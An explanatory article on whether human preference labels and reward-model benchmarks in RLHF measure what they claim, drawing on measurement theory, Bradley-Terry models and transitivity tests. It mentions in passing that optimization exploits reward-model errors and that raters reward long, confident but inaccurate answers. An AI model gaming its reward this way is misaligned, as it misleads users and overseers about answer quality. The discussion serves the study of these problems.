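# Human preference as a latent construct: do preference labels and reward model benchmarks measure what they claim to?

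## Preference labels, reward models and the basic terms of measurement

A preference label is a recorded human judgment of a language model's answers, usually a choice of the better of two. Developers of AI assistants collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

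The procedure depends on the assumption that the people who give the labels, known as raters, have preferences and that their clicks record them. Nobody can observe the preferences themselves. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure intelligence or anxiety, and the terms they developed for it fit preference labels closely.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers use preference labels for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check the solution to an equation, but not which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. People can often judge this, even when they could not have written the better one themselves. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives this ability as the main reason for collecting comparisons.

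In the simplest format, a rater reads a user's question and two answers, then picks one. An early Anthropic interface instead used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, allowed ties. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, raters ranked four to nine answers to each question, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They worked from several pages of instructions on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, though most labs keep such instructions private.

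Whatever the format, developers mostly reduce the result to a single bit recording which answer was chosen and which was rejected, and so discard how strongly the rater felt. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep that information by adding a term to the reward model's training loss that required a wider score gap where the preference was stronger, but it removed the term for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much. The labels are expensive for something so simple, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and says much of the first batches is thrown away.

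To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number for a whole answer. For each labelled pair, the model scores both answers, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of a difference in underlying strength. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices. The score depends only on the question and the answer, not on the rater, so when five people disagree about a pair, the model treats their choices as five observations of the same difference in scores.

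Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, comes last. The assistant generates answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat this many times and subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point. They do this because the reward model only approximates what people want, and hard optimization exploits its errors.

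RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mainly teaches style, tone and other qualities that people value but find hard to write down. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers, so the labels matter just as much.

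### Benchmarks and LLM judges

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before they train against it. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of answers with reference labels, and a reward model's score is its rate of agreement with those labels. RewardBench was the first, and Lambert lists nineteen more, covering mathematics, images, several languages and software agents, among other things. Some reference labels come from problems with a known solution, and others from someone's judgment. Lambert calls accuracy on these benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model stands in for what people want from an assistant, and the benchmark stands in for how well the reward model will serve in training.

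An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to do a human rater's work. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants, contains a user's question, two answers and an instruction to choose A, B or a tie, ignoring the answers' length and order. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, group the uses of judges into scoring finished models, supplying feedback during training and producing labelled data. A judge can therefore replace people at almost any stage. Early studies vetted judges mainly by showing that their verdicts correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this shows little if the human judgments are themselves in doubt.

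The same objection applies to benchmarks. Reward models are trained on human labels, and the reference labels used to test them often come from humans too, either directly or through a judge. If the raters behind both sets of labels favour long answers, a reward model that has learned to favour them will score well on the benchmark.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduce the basic terms with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error:

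$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $h$ is the height, $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$-th reading and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in that reading. If the ruler has no bias, the average reading approaches $h$ as the number of readings grows.

Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from things like income, education and occupation. It is a construct, which is an unobserved attribute that people intend to measure. Operationalization turns a construct into a procedure that yields numbers. Using income alone is a crude operationalization of status, because it would underestimate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. The latent variable is the quantity in the statistical model that represents the construct, and analysts infer it from the responses.

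In RLHF, the construct might be a rater's preference or the helpfulness of an answer, and developers do not always specify which. The instructions, the pair of answers on the screen and the forced choice are its operationalization. The latent variable is the underlying score that the reward model estimates. The same construct can always be operationalized in other ways, and the results may not agree. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how fluency was measured in studies that use SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. Later researchers had LLM judges score single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose between two, and one team did not define fluency.

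Reliability is the share of variation in scores that is not measurement error, under a stated measurement design. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. If a man who weighs 80 kg steps on a bathroom scale five times and it reads 83 each time, the scale is perfectly reliable but reads 3 kg too high. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a statistics text, classes that kind of error as bias and treats weighing as a valid way to measure weight even on a faulty scale. Using the scale to measure body fat would be invalid even after it was repaired. A weightlifter and an office worker of the same height could both consistently weigh 95 kg but have different amounts of fat, and weighing them again would not reveal the difference.

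Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case of this kind. American health systems used statistical models to pick patients for extra care, and the models predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because their access to care differed. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a larger share. The error was in using cost to measure need, so more precise cost records would not have fixed it.

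The reliability of preference labels depends on the measurement design. If a rater makes the same choice when shown a pair twice, but a different rater disagrees, the labels are reliable across occasions but not across people. Jacobs and Wallach discuss only stability over time and leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative models. Agreement is essential for preference labels because the raters are the measuring instrument. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, yet *Validity in Psychological Tests*, an online textbook chapter, cites a review in which reliability was often the only evidence that psychologists offered for their measures.

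### Where the vocabulary comes from

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked between 1950 and 1954 on what researchers should establish before they publish a test. A subcommittee of Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated the idea, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set it out at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. It was meant for tests for which no outside criterion gives the right answer. Suppose a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and researchers need other evidence to tell which. If the score also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and has almost no relation to social class or career aims, ambition becomes the poorer explanation.

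Cronbach and Meehl also held that people can come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. People first understood temperature through touch, and thermometer readings agreed with what they felt. They now trust the thermometer more than touch because of further evidence, such as melting points that barely varied from one sample to the next. A reward model might in principle become more trustworthy than its raters in the same way, but it would also need evidence beyond its agreement with them.

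Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test. The same preference labels could be good evidence of which answer people click on and poor evidence of which answer is medically sound. He applied this principle to attributes of objects as well as persons, including the quality of artistic products, so it also covers the helpfulness of an answer. He named two threats to validity, which are that a measure can miss part of its construct or can pick up something extra, which he described as "excess reliable variance". If long answers win regardless of quality this week, they will probably win next week too, and that agreement will raise the labels' score on a consistency check.

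Messick folded the older "types" of validity into a single argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. Four of them bear most directly on preference labels:

- Content evidence: the questions and criteria cover what belongs to the construct and little else.
- Convergent evidence: the scores agree with other sound measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant evidence: the scores do not follow things outside the construct, such as an answer's length.
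- Predictive evidence: the scores forecast outcomes they ought to forecast, such as the quality of an assistant trained on them.

Convergent evidence is both the easiest kind to collect and to overrate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures is falsely reassuring if neither has been validated.

Their paper, on fairness in automated decisions, gave machine learning researchers a way to distinguish a construct from its operationalization. Others have since applied the approach to language models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions about RLHF labels. They found that the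 usual practice assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal.

### Five raters, two answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and sounds more confident but is no more accurate. Five raters must independently pick the better answer, and three choose B while two choose A.

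A developer who goes by majority vote will record B as chosen and A as rejected, and the disagreement disappears. A developer who keeps all five labels will push the reward model towards a small advantage for B, equivalent to B winning 60% of comparisons. Either way B comes out ahead, and the split could mean any of these things:

- Some raters slipped. Even if each of them had a 70% chance of choosing A, a majority of five would choose B about one time in six.
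- They have different tastes. Three like a thorough answer, two like a brief one, and all five would choose the same way tomorrow.
- They read "better" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Perhaps two raters here judged accuracy and three judged reassurance.
- B's length and confident tone pulled some raters towards it, although those same raters would agree that accuracy is what counts.
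- Some raters had no preference at all. They could not tell the answers apart, the interface offered no tie, and they clicked on one. If all five had tossed coins, a 3-to-2 split in one direction or the other would turn up 62.5% of the time.

Each explanation needs a different remedy. More raters would help if the cause is slips, but would do harm if raters are drawn to longer answers, since fifty raters would only put B ahead with greater certainty. Different readings of "better" require clearer instructions, and different tastes require a reward model that does not reduce everyone's preferences to one score. The five clicks are the same in every case, so telling the cases apart requires other data, such as the same raters' choices a week later, or their choices once someone has cut B down to the length of A.

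## What "true preference" can mean

In the medicine example, three raters chose B and two chose A. We can't call any of those choices mistaken until we say what they were supposed to measure. People who collect labels use "preference" to mean several different things, and measurement theorists disagree about what would make a measurement of any of them true.

### What a label could measure

Take one of the three raters who chose B. She has no medical training, she likes thorough answers, and she is working through a batch of pairs for a data vendor. Her click could serve as a measure of at least four things:

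- Her own taste. If she would pick B again tomorrow, the click is good evidence that she likes answers such as B.
- The majority view of some population, such as the assistant's users. One click says almost nothing about this. Even if all five raters were a random sample of users, three votes out of five would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of users favoring B.
- The quality of the answer. B is no more accurate than A, so if quality means accuracy, her click for B is simply wrong.
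- The interest of the user who asked. This depends on facts she can't see, such as whether B's confident tone will stop the user from calling a pharmacist.

The same click is therefore a valid measure of her taste and an invalid measure of accuracy.

A developer's instructions influence which kind of preference a rater tries to report. InstructGPT's raters judged answers against written criteria rather than by what they would enjoy reading. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such labels "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. It distinguishes them from welfare preferences, which concern only what benefits the person choosing, and from all-things-considered preferences, which also include moral and legal reasons. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes, the result is a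 fair measure of what would please those users but a poor measure of whether the model should produce the stories, because the question left out the law and the copyright holders. Judgments of harm can fail in a similar way. If most raters don't recognize an antisemitic trope, their majority vote accurately records what they noticed but is wrong about the harm.

Choosing an object still leaves open what it would mean for a label to track it. Measurement theory and philosophy offer four main accounts.

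### The average of repeated judgments

In classical test theory, the most widely used statistical theory of test scores, the true score is the average that repeated measurement under the same conditions would give. People remember their earlier answers, so nobody can run these repetitions. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who gave the theory its standard form in 1968, borrowed a thought experiment to get around this. Someone asks Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks him again, repeating the process many times. Mr. Brown's true score is the proportion of times he says yes.

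Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, shows that this definition takes for granted that errors average out. Astronomers who measured a planet's position many times also assumed this, but their assumption could have been false. Lord and Novick had no such series of measurements, so they defined the true score as the average that one would have, which makes the errors average out by definition. Every label therefore has a true score, and no data could show otherwise.

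Suppose a rater compared responses A and B 100 times, with her memory wiped after each viewing, and chose B 80 times. Her true score for B would be about 0.8. Now suppose she favors B only because it is longer, and would choose each response equally often if B were cut to A's length. Her true score for the original pair would still be about 0.8, because a bias that repeats on every viewing is part of the true score. Only the variation in her choices between viewings counts as error.

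Random error alone can also make a true score differ from what the test is meant to measure. Borsboom's example is Alzheimer's disease, which doctors could confirm only at autopsy when he wrote. Suppose a positive diagnosis scores 1 and a negative one 0, and the test correctly diagnoses 80% of people with the disease and 70% of people without it. A patient with the disease then has a true score of 0.8 and a healthy person has one of 0.3, although the correct scores are 1 and 0. Borsboom also invents a test that adds up answers about wanting to be a military leader, an arithmetic problem and being over six feet tall, then multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and it would probably be highly reliable.

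The analyst must also decide what can vary "under the same conditions", and that decision determines what counts as error. Borsboom asks what is supposed to vary between Mr. Brown's brainwashings. If nothing varies, it is unclear why his answers would differ, but if everything varies, the conditions could include extreme cases such as answering under water. Suppose our rater picks B 90% of the time when it appears on the left of the screen and 70% when it appears on the right. If the interface always puts B on the left, her true score is 0.9 and includes her bias toward the left. If the interface places the answers at random, her true score is 0.8 and the same bias counts as error. A developer can estimate either score without learning what it measures.

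### A real attribute that changes the choice

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a stricter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. For the medicine labels to measure accuracy, answers must differ in accuracy, and those differences must affect what raters click.

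This rules out the common shortcut of treating a high correlation as proof of measurement. Borsboom points out that height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a scale does not measure height. Similarly, if raters looked only at length, and longer answers happened to be more accurate in some batch, their labels would correlate with accuracy even though accuracy had no effect on the labels. The correlation would disappear once an assistant learned to write long answers that were wrong.

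The causal standard suits preference labels better than it suits many psychological tests, because researchers can edit an answer directly, which they can't do with a person's intelligence. They could insert a false claim about dosage into answer A while keeping its length and tone, then show the pair to new raters. If the votes moved away from A, that would show that accuracy has some effect on the choice. If the votes stayed near three to two in a large enough sample, the labels on this pair would not be measuring accuracy.

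The condition that a preference exists is harder to meet, because some raters may have no preference until the task prompts them to construct one, and others may click without forming one at all. Helpfulness raises a different problem, because it may be what Borsboom calls an index. His example is socioeconomic status, which he says nobody measures, since salary, education and neighborhood make up a person's status rather than result from it. He says the choice of ingredients in an index is a matter of convention and usefulness. If helpfulness is an index of accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone, researchers can ask whether labels validly measure each of these, but the developer has to choose and defend the weights, because data can't determine which weights are correct.

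Reward models treat the five clicks as observations of one difference in scores, and this assumes that the difference is real. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that latent variable models can't be interpreted consistently without that assumption. Developers who regard the reward score as only a useful summary can still use it, but they can no longer claim that the raters' clicks were noisy readings of something.

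The causal standard sets a low bar for practical use. Borsboom's dissertation treats validity as all or nothing and leaves the quality of measurement to other parts of the theory. A rater who responds slightly to accuracy and strongly to length would therefore count as a valid instrument for measuring accuracy. A developer would also want to know how much each factor influences the rater.

### An argument for a particular use

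In Messick's view, labels are valid only under a particular interpretation. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turns this into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use the scores writes out the steps from the raw responses to the conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each step, and then checks whether they are plausible. More ambitious conclusions need more support.

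Suppose a developer wants to conclude from the three-to-two vote that the assistant should answer medicine questions in the style of B. The argument might run like this:

1. The clicks record what the raters judged, which assumes that they read both answers and did not click at random.
2. They would judge the same way on another day and with the answers in the other order.
3. Users would agree with them, although vendors may recruit people who differ from users in age, education or patience.
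4. What users judge better is better for them.

A developer who only wants to predict what the same raters will click next week can stop after the second step. Training an assistant for the public requires all four steps, and the fourth is doubtful here because most users can't check a claim about drug interactions.

What counts as contamination also depends on the interpretation. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Likewise, B's reassuring tone is a contaminant if the labels are supposed to measure accuracy, but part of the construct if they are supposed to measure how well an answer calms a worried patient.

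Critics think this account makes the word "validity" cover too much. Messick counts the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek objects, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, that what a score means and whether someone should use it are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence. For example, preference labels could measure users' taste very well and still be bad training data. Borsboom disputes that validity is a property of interpretations. He describes a one-question test, "write down a number between 70 and 130", and interprets its scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for that interpretation is excellent even though the test is worthless.

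Shepard (2016) replies that a simple definition should not be an end in itself. Validation is a form of theory testing, so its complexity is unsurprising. For preference labels, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because the editing experiment that the causal standard calls for would also be some of the best evidence Kane's developer could offer. Writing out the steps also shows which experiments are missing. But Kane's approach leaves the choice of conclusion to the developer, so it doesn't settle which preference to aim for.

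### What the rater would choose if she knew more

Many people use "true preference" to mean what a person would want after learning the facts and thinking it over. A rater who chose response B over response A because B sounded authoritative might switch to A if told that B was no more accurate. If she would, then on this account A was her true preference all along, and her original choice was an error even if she would have repeated it a hundred times.

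Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find versions of this idea in ideal observer theories in ethics and in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. They consider it a partial solution that works when a preference changes because someone learned something, since the later preference is then in a clear sense better founded. It works badly when the change comes from drift, an act of will, or getting used to bad circumstances. If months of chatting with a confident assistant leave our rater impatient with cautious answers, her new preference is no better informed than the old one, and the account doesn't determine which to satisfy.

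Reflection may also leave a person without a preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. That person might neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, because the two are good in such different ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. An informed rater could have the same gap between an accurate answer that frightens a patient and a vaguer one that calms them, but a forced choice would still record one answer as preferred.

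More labels from uninformed raters can't define what those raters would prefer if they were informed and had time to reflect. Developers can get closer by showing raters a pharmacist's note or giving them more time, but someone has to decide which facts to supply and when a rater has reflected enough, and those decisions are judgments about how people ought to form preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should instead meet the standards proper to its role, which include respecting a user's values, admitting uncertainty and not pretending to know the answer to a hard choice. On this view, RLHF labels are examples from which a model learns those standards, and RLHF does not recover a "true reward function" in a person's head. This fits how raters work, since they are given criteria to apply. It also shifts the disagreement to what the criteria should be, which the paper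 says society will have to settle collectively.

### When raters judge the learner

A rater can also consider what the model will do with her label. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's stated preferences depend on how capable they believe the system in training is. They used simulated driving because most people understand its trade-offs. Some participants first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. Others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video.

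Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car drove the same route legally for the same amount of time. In one clip, it drove faster and made a maneuver that a clumsy driver might botch, such as overtaking a slow car that it stayed behind in the other clip. The instructions said that the answers would help improve a self-driving car.

Participants who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If there were no ties, this would mean that a random member of the crash group was more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the controls, so the study doesn't show whether watching good driving made people bolder, watching the crash made them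 warier, or both.

The evidence is moderate. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covered 46 in each group after random removals to equalize group sizes. It included only answers given with extreme confidence. The attention and confidence filters both came after the videos, so if the videos affected attention or confidence, the filters could themselves have created differences between the groups. The participants judged driving clips, whereas raters of chat answers may think less about what the system will do next.

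The clips were identical across groups, so the difference in labels came from beliefs about the driver. On the true-score account this difference is not an error, since each video creates its own conditions and its own true score, but on the causal account the labels partly reflected something other than the driving on the screen. The result also adds what the model ought to learn to the list of things "true preference" can mean. A rater who thinks an assistant often invents medical facts might choose the short answer A to teach it to say less, even if she finds B more useful.

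Dandekar and colleagues also say that raters should hold whichever beliefs lead to labels that produce the best-performing system after training. This defines the informed preference precisely, and they tested it in a small simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. When the simulated agent had full control of its moves, labels that assumed full control led to an average return of 7.92, against 3.47 for labels that assumed half its moves would be random. When half the moves really were random, the labels that assumed so did better, at −7.36 against −8.45. But the best beliefs did not always match the agent's actual control, since labels that assumed full control still did better when 10% of moves were random. The researchers could rank the results only because they had written the grid's rewards. Developers of systems that give advice about medicines hope to get that ranking from the labels.

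### Whether anyone needs a true preference

One can reasonably argue that "true preference" is a convenient fiction. Borsboom describes a long empiricist tradition that treats theoretical terms as useful devices for summarizing observations, with no reference to anything beyond them. He rejects that view for attributes such as intelligence, but he thinks the true score itself is best regarded as a fiction, because it describes what would happen if a person were tested repeatedly and brainwashed between tests, which is impossible.

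Choices also fit too many explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may like apples better, or their utility function, the scale that is supposed to represent their preferences, may assign a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that even a rule of favoring simpler explanations can't separate the ordinary reading of people's choices from one in which they are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. If behavior can't settle what someone prefers without further assumptions about how they choose, a developer might as well drop the hidden preference and work with the choices.

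The practical reply is that prediction and training need only a stable pattern in raters' choices, whether or not a "true preference" lies behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that many labels reflect genuine preferences, accept part of this. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they consider that a measurable weak preference and think training on it can be defensible.

The reply is sound for prediction if the new pairs resemble the old ones. But a stable regularity can come from wording or presentation order as easily as from anything the rater values, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues limit their concession. Usefulness alone doesn't make something a measurement either. Borsboom gives the example of a well-known intelligence test whose heavy box would be useful for hitting people, a use unrelated to whether the test measures intelligence.

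A regularity has to hold more broadly for training than for prediction, because training changes the answers. The assistant keeps producing new text that the reward model scores highly, and the regularity has to hold for that text too. Suppose that accurate answers in the training data also tend to be long. A reward model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length could then predict this month's clicks equally well. Their scores would diverge once the assistant began to write long, inaccurate answers, but by then the developer would already be training on one of them.

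## How choices between two answers become scores

Developers turn raters' choices into scores by relying on a theory of how people choose. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published it in 1927 and used it to place things such as social values on a scale. The theory assumes that each answer has a fixed utility, that a rater's impression of it varies randomly with each viewing, and that the rater picks the answer that seems better at that moment. A reward model's score estimates this utility, so what the score means depends on whether people choose in roughly this way.

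### Utility plus noise

Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the utilities of two answers. The rater's impressions of them are

$$U_A = s_A + \epsilon_A, \qquad U_B = s_B + \epsilon_B$$

where $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are independent noise from the same distribution. The rater picks A when $U_A > U_B$, which is the same as $\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A < s_A - s_B$. The chance of picking A therefore depends only on the difference in utility and the shape of the noise. Economists call this a random utility model.

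Thurstone assumed normal noise. If each noise term has standard deviation $\tau$, the difference between the two is also normal, with standard deviation $\tau\sqrt{2}$, so

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

The Bradley-Terry model results from a different choice of noise, the Gumbel distribution. It looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, and a draw from it falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Write $d$ for $s_A - s_B$. If A's noise happens to be $x$, A wins whenever B's noise is below $x + d$. Averaging over every possible $x$ gives

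$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}} e^{-e^{-(x+d)}}\,dx = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 2 into 88%.

Ernst Zermelo had the same formula in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). It also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Statisticians usually prefer it to Thurstone's version because it is easier to compute and allows for more upsets.

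### Fitting the scores

A reward model assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a question $x$. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximizing the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

A pair with equal scores contributes −0.69 to this sum. A pair contributes −0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and −2.13 if it is 2 points behind, so confident wrong predictions lower the sum the most. In the medicine example, the sum is highest when the predicted chance of B matches its 60% share of the votes, which puts B ahead by 0.41 points.

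When only the model's output layer is trained, this amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Unlike a chess rating, which belongs to one player, a reward model's score is computed from the text, so the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

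The model also predicts results for pairs it was not fitted to. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over a third answer, C, 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so raters should choose A over C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84.5% of the time. (Thurstone's model predicts 85.3%.) If raters chose A over C only 70% of the time, no set of scores could reproduce all three results.

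Detecting this takes a fair number of votes. With 100 votes on each pair, three results of 70% would depart from the model by about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive. With only ten, the departure would be 0.7 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from chance.

### What the choices cannot determine

Only differences between scores matter, so analysts have to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making all scores sum to zero. The labels used for reward models leave even more undetermined, because raters normally compare answers to the same question. A developer could add 5 points to every answer about medicine and subtract 5 from every answer about poetry without changing the probability of any label. The labels therefore can't show whether a medical answer that scores 5 is better than a poem that scores 3.

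The choices don't determine the unit of the scores either. If the utilities differ by 2 and the noise has a scale of 2, A wins 73% of the time, the same as when both numbers are 1. Bradley-Terry sets the noise scale to 1, so a wide spread of scores can mean that the answers differ a lot or that the raters are careful. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that a developer can raise the share of correct labels either by finding better raters or by showing them more varied answers.

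The noise may also differ from one pair to the next. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the rater gives it, and $\eta$ is a default leaning, such as a liking for the answer on the left. An even split can mean that the answers are equally good ($\Delta = 0$) or that the difference is too well hidden for raters to notice ($\beta$ near 0). Bradley-Terry treats both as a small difference in quality. The second case is the dangerous one, because a fluent answer with a subtle error belongs there.

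More labels of the same kind can't separate the three quantities. That requires other evidence, such as how long raters took or what happens when they get help checking the facts. Xing proves that if $\eta$ can vary freely between pairs, any set of quality scores is compatible with any set of choice rates. Even when attention is known and there is no default leaning, halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to find out which answer is better.

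### The same formula in educational testing

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test performance in which a person of ability $\theta_p$ answers question $i$, of difficulty $b_i$, correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_p - b_i)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the person and the question as the two competitors. A person whose ability is 1 point above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time. The zero point is again arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note the structural difference that people are compared only with questions, not with each other.

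In preference data, both competitors are answers, and the formula has no term for the person who judges them. Item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, provides ways to add one.

### Testing the assumptions

A single score per answer implies that choices are consistent in ways that can be checked. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A also beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two matches. Every random utility model with independent, identically distributed noise implies both. With A beating B and B beating C 70% of the time, the possible results for A against C sort out as follows:

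| A beats C | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 84.5% | Bradley-Terry fits exactly |
| 70% | Bradley-Terry fails, but strong transitivity holds |
| 60% | Strong transitivity fails, so no noise distribution of this kind can rescue a single score |
| 40% | Weak transitivity fails, and the majorities run in a circle |

These conditions apply to rates, and a circle in single votes is much weaker evidence than a circle in rates. If Bradley-Terry were exactly true at 70%, 70% and 84.5%, one vote on each pair would still produce a circle 15% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports circles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when these older models acted as judges. It interprets the higher rates as a sign of inconsistency, but they could equally come from ordinary noise around one ordering.

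Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dealt with this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking how many violations noise alone would produce. They had seven open-weight language models repeatedly compare every pair in sets of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. The items were jokes, cities, isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, violations of strong transitivity exceeded what any random utility model would allow, and holding the wording and order constant did not remove them. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. These results are good evidence that an LLM judge's choices can fail to reflect a single noisy ordering, at least for models of this size.

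For human raters, the best test here uses votes from Chatbot Arena, where the competitors are whole models. Xing uses the fact that Bradley-Terry scores can match the win rates exactly only if the log-odds around every circle of comparisons add up to zero. (If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, so no scores match exactly.) Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was circular, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The departure from Bradley-Terry is real but small, amounting to a loss of at most 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Since the votes mix many people and questions, the test can't show whether any one person's preferences are circular.

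Failing to find violations of transitivity proves little, because most tests assume transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, so a small sample will almost always pass. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead requires evidence that weak transitivity holds. By the test's large-sample threshold, splits of 7–3, 7–3 and 8–2 among three answers are not enough to establish it, but splits of 14–6, 14–6 and 17–3 are. Many preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, too few to run the test on individual answers.

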